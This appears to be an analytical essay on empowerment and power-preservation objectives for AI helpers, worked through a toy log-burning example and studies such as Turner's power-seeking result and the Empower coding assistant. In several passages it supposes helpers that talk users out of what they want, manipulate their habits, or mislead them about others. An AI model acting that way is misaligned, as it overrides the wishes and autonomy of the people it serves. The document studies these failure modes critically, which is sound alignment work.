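The losses are smaller because lower stock levels are further away and so are discounted more. In the experiment proposed earlier, the weight at which the helper would start talking the user out of fires rises from 0.88 to about 1.16 in a four-state episode, and from 0.015 to 0.019 in a hundred-state episode. The designer can use a slightly higher weight before this happens, but using up stock still counts as a loss.

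### What a helper would do with it

A helper needs one number for the whole future and for everybody in it. Heitzig and Potham first combine the power of all the people in a state:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)), summed over people

They then combine the states:

L = −log₂ of the average of (Σ γᵤ 2^(−η P(s)))^ρ

The inner sum runs over the states on a path, and the average is over the possible paths. The factor γᵤ is the helper's discount for the state u steps ahead. The parameters ξ, η and ρ set how strongly the helper dislikes inequality between people, inequality between moments, and uncertainty, respectively.

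For one person, with all three parameters at 1, each state adds a penalty of 1 divided by the effective number of goals within reach, and the helper does best by keeping the total penalty low. Over the four states of the log game, with a discount factor of 0.9 for both the person and the helper, burning one log per step scores −0.91 bits and leaving the store full scores −0.20 bits. The helper therefore still does better when the logs are left unburned.

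This comparison requires episodes of equal length. Every state lowers the score, so an episode that stops early scores better than one that continues. Suppose a person has a single log. Keeping it for four states scores −0.93, while burning it at once and spending the remaining three states without a log scores −1.58. But if the modeler ends the episode when the log is gone, burning it scores −0.54, which is better than keeping it. A helper built on that model would favor burning the log because that shortens the episode, not because of the warmth.

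The inequality term counts against spending by people with little power. Heitzig and Potham show that, with ξ = 1, if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to a single other person who already had 1 bit can make up for the loss. Unlike a helper that adds up both people's scores, a helper using this term would oppose someone giving their last option to a friend who could gain far more from it.

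Their analysis is more encouraging about obedience. Consider a person who wants one of two irreversible things done and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers in a row it will require before it acts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891 if the robot acts on the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. It has a reason to obey eventually because a goal it postpones forever has a capability of zero. By contrast, a helper maximizing empowerment in the log game could plan another short delay at every step. But the proposition assumes that the robot commits to the rule and cares only about the person's power at that moment, so it does not show that a far-sighted robot would light the last fire as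 promptly.

Heitzig and Potham's robot may also have less reason to persuade people. It holds no belief about which goal a person has, so it gains nothing by changing that goal unless its model of the world describes how people's wants shift and how their behavior shifts with them. Heitzig and Potham concede that the robot might mislead people about each other's behavior where false beliefs would help those people attain more.

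All of this is analysis of small invented situations. The paper reports no trained helper.

### Where goals and empowerment meet

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is how many bits someone who watched the path of states could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove that four quantities always come in this order:

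floor set by goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that the person's actual actions pass to the path ≤ empowerment

The floor exists because, if people usually attain the goals they pursue, an observer can guess the goal from what they attained. With two equally likely goals and a 90% success rate, the floor is 0.53 bits, and it rises to the full 1 bit as success becomes certain.

The one-log example shows how consumption affects the chain. Suppose the person can wait or carve the log into one of three objects, which are the only goals, and the horizon is one step with no discount. Before the carving, the floor, the revelation and the information in the person's actions are all log₂ 3 (1.585 bits), and empowerment is 2 bits. Afterward, all four are zero. Goal-based power becomes minus infinity because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, using the opposite convention to coverage, exclude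 any goal the person attained before the observation starts. The measure therefore treats someone who has finished a project as totally helpless until another project is available.

The chain is more useful against empowerment's tendency to reward influence that serves nobody. In the earlier example of four goals and seven switches, goal revelation and every attainment capability are zero under the design with higher empowerment. Under the other design, the person can attain every goal, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. With more switches or more steps, the useless design's lead in empowerment grows without limit.

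Maximizing revelation would not be safe either. A helper could make a spoon whenever someone orders a bowl, and a bowl whenever they order a spoon. Nobody would get what they ordered, but revelation would stay the same, because an observer who knows about the swap could still learn as much about what the person wanted. Only the goal-based measure at the end of the chain guarantees anything about whether people get what they want.

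In a simulation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, which led with random probabilities to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The ordering of empowerment, revelation and the floor held in all 50,000 states, with averages of 0.585, 0.497 and 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8%. This agreement is modest given that the setting favors it, since no outcome was useless to the person and no interface was miswired. The environments lasted a single step, so they included no stock that a person could run down.

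### POWER and the present state

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set their work beside a result by Alexander Turner, who had earlier helped to devise attainable utility preservation, and four others. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), they proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Their measure, POWER, averages over many reward functions:

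POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (the best total discounted reward from s − the reward of s itself)

The subtraction removes the reward of the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each of the four states in the one-log example has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A person with the log can keep it or move to any of the other three states, and the best of the four rewards averages 0.8. After carving a bowl, they can get only the bowl's reward, which averages 0.5, so carving lowers the average best reward available to them by 0.3.

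The formula gives a worse result for a fire than for a bowl. If a fire burns for one step and leaves ash forever, the formula subtracts the fire's reward while it burns and counts only the ash to come. The burning state therefore scores 0.5, the same as ash alone, however pleasant the fire is. Before the person lights the fire, it adds to the score as something they could have, but once lit it adds nothing.

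Adding the present state's reward back would change little. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the present reward averages 0.5 whether the state contains a fire or a heap of ash, so every score would rise by the same amount. To make the fire count for more, the designer would have to include the present reward and also assume that people tend to prefer fires to ash.

POWER resembles Kreps's formula, which uses the most value a set of options could provide under each possible taste. But Kreps's tastes belong to the person choosing, while POWER's randomly drawn rewards also fall on things nobody wants. Letting the log become a useless dial as well would therefore raise the score from 0.8 to 0.83. Turner and the others built the measure to study what agents seek for themselves, and did not propose it as a goal for helpers.

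### Options the person actually uses

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* bases its helper on effective empowerment, the influence people's actual actions have, partly because a helper can estimate it from observed behavior. Unused options add nothing to this score, so it seems like a natural way to prevent hoarding.

The simplest case is one step in a store that still has a log. The person burns a log with probability q and otherwise waits. The next state shows which they did, so the information that passes from action to state is the entropy of the choice:

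H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

The score is zero for someone who never burns a log and for someone who always does. It reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when a person is equally likely to burn a log or not. The table gives the total score over the four states of the log game, starting from three logs, for people with different habits.

| Chance of burning a log at each step | Bits in one step | Total over four states | Average number of fires in the first three steps |
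|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.88 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.53 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under a measure based on options actually used, an untouched hoard no longer has an advantage, but steady consumption still earns no credit. If a person reliably burns a log per step, the helper in the log game scores zero whether it does nothing, blocks the fireplace, gathers wood or persuades the person to stop, so it has no reason to interfere or to help. If it could influence the person's habits, it would score highest by making the person indecisive.

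Over a longer period, the preference for keeping logs returns in a weaker form. Burning the only log ends all further scoring, so a far-sighted helper scores higher when the person might burn it but usually doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the helper does best if the person burns the log with a probability of about 17% at each step, so that it lasts six steps on average. At 0.99, the best probability is about 3%, and the log lasts about thirty steps.

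Whether someone appears undecided also depends on what the state records. A sensible person might burn a log on every cold evening and on no mild one. If the state includes the weather, it determines their choice, and the score is zero. If it leaves out the weather and half the evenings are cold, the same behavior scores 1 bit. A helper that pooled data from many households, half of which always lit a fire and half of which never did, would also get 1 bit, even though nobody was undecided.

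These figures cover only the next state. The helper in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* considers a state at a random later time. By then the log may be gone whatever the person does today, so the score is even lower.

### Adding what the person wants

None of these measures gives an agent a reason to light a fire in particular. The direct remedy is to add such a reason, as Du and colleagues did in their lander experiment. The empowerment term helped when its weight was small, but kept the craft hovering when its weight was large.

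Heitzig and Potham's formula gives every possible goal the same weight, but they suggest that a helper could instead weight goals by how likely the person is to have them, updating the weights as it observes the person. In the one-log example, suppose the helper assigns probability p to the person wanting a bowl and divides the rest equally among the log and the other two objects. Carving the bowl then raises the person's power if p exceeds about 0.82. Below that, the helper prefers to keep the log whole.

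This is the most convincing goal-based repair, because the fire or the bowl counts for more than the alternatives when the person wants it more. But the formula then amounts to a cautious form of goal inference that requires strong evidence before approving an irreversible step. Heitzig and Potham describe the range between the two approaches as a dial, set by how quickly the helper learns and unlearns.

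Heitzig and Potham also propose using long-term power as a limit on a helper that otherwise serves its user. In one version, an action is permissible only if the power that follows it is, on balance, at least as good as staying at today's level indefinitely. Helping someone burn their last log fails this test if their store will then stay empty for good. If the person is going to burn it whatever the helper does, every available action fails, including doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. Weighing long-term power against enjoyment would at least allow the fire if it were enjoyable enough, whereas the limit forbids it however enjoyable it is.

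### Doing the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues take a different approach in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to write only what the programmer would almost certainly have written anyway. It uses the same quantity as the log-burning calculation. A person's effective empowerment at the next piece of text cannot exceed the entropy of what they will write. Routine code is predictable, so writing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, and the assistant may as well write it for them.

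In training, a language model estimates how probable each continuation of an existing program is. The rule selects the longest continuation whose overall probability is still above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is one half and the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The combined probability is 0.68 for the first three words and 0.41 for all four, so the assistant learns to write three words and let the programmer decide what comes next.

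Ellis and colleagues trained three open models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. In a double-blind study, 18 people then used the resulting assistant, Empower, and a baseline called Base-20. Participants said they preferred Empower in 78% of cases (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the baseline's, and Empower made 38% fewer suggestions. The plain-language summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that finishes the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. This is early evidence about coding assistants, since the study had only 18 participants and one kind of task.

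The study does not test consumption, because writing text does not use up a limited supply. A programmer who dislikes a suggestion can reject or delete it and still write as many lines as before.

In the log store, though, the same rule would make a helper behave quite differently from an empowerment maximizer. Someone who lights a fire at six every evening is predictable, so the helper would light it for them. It wouldn't hoard the logs or try to change the habit, and it would leave the unusual evenings to the person. But with a threshold of 0.85, the helper would also act for a person who burns a log nine evenings in ten, and on the tenth it would burn one that the person meant to keep. A programmer can undo that kind of mistake with a keystroke, but a burned log is gone, so the threshold would have to depend on what the action uses up.
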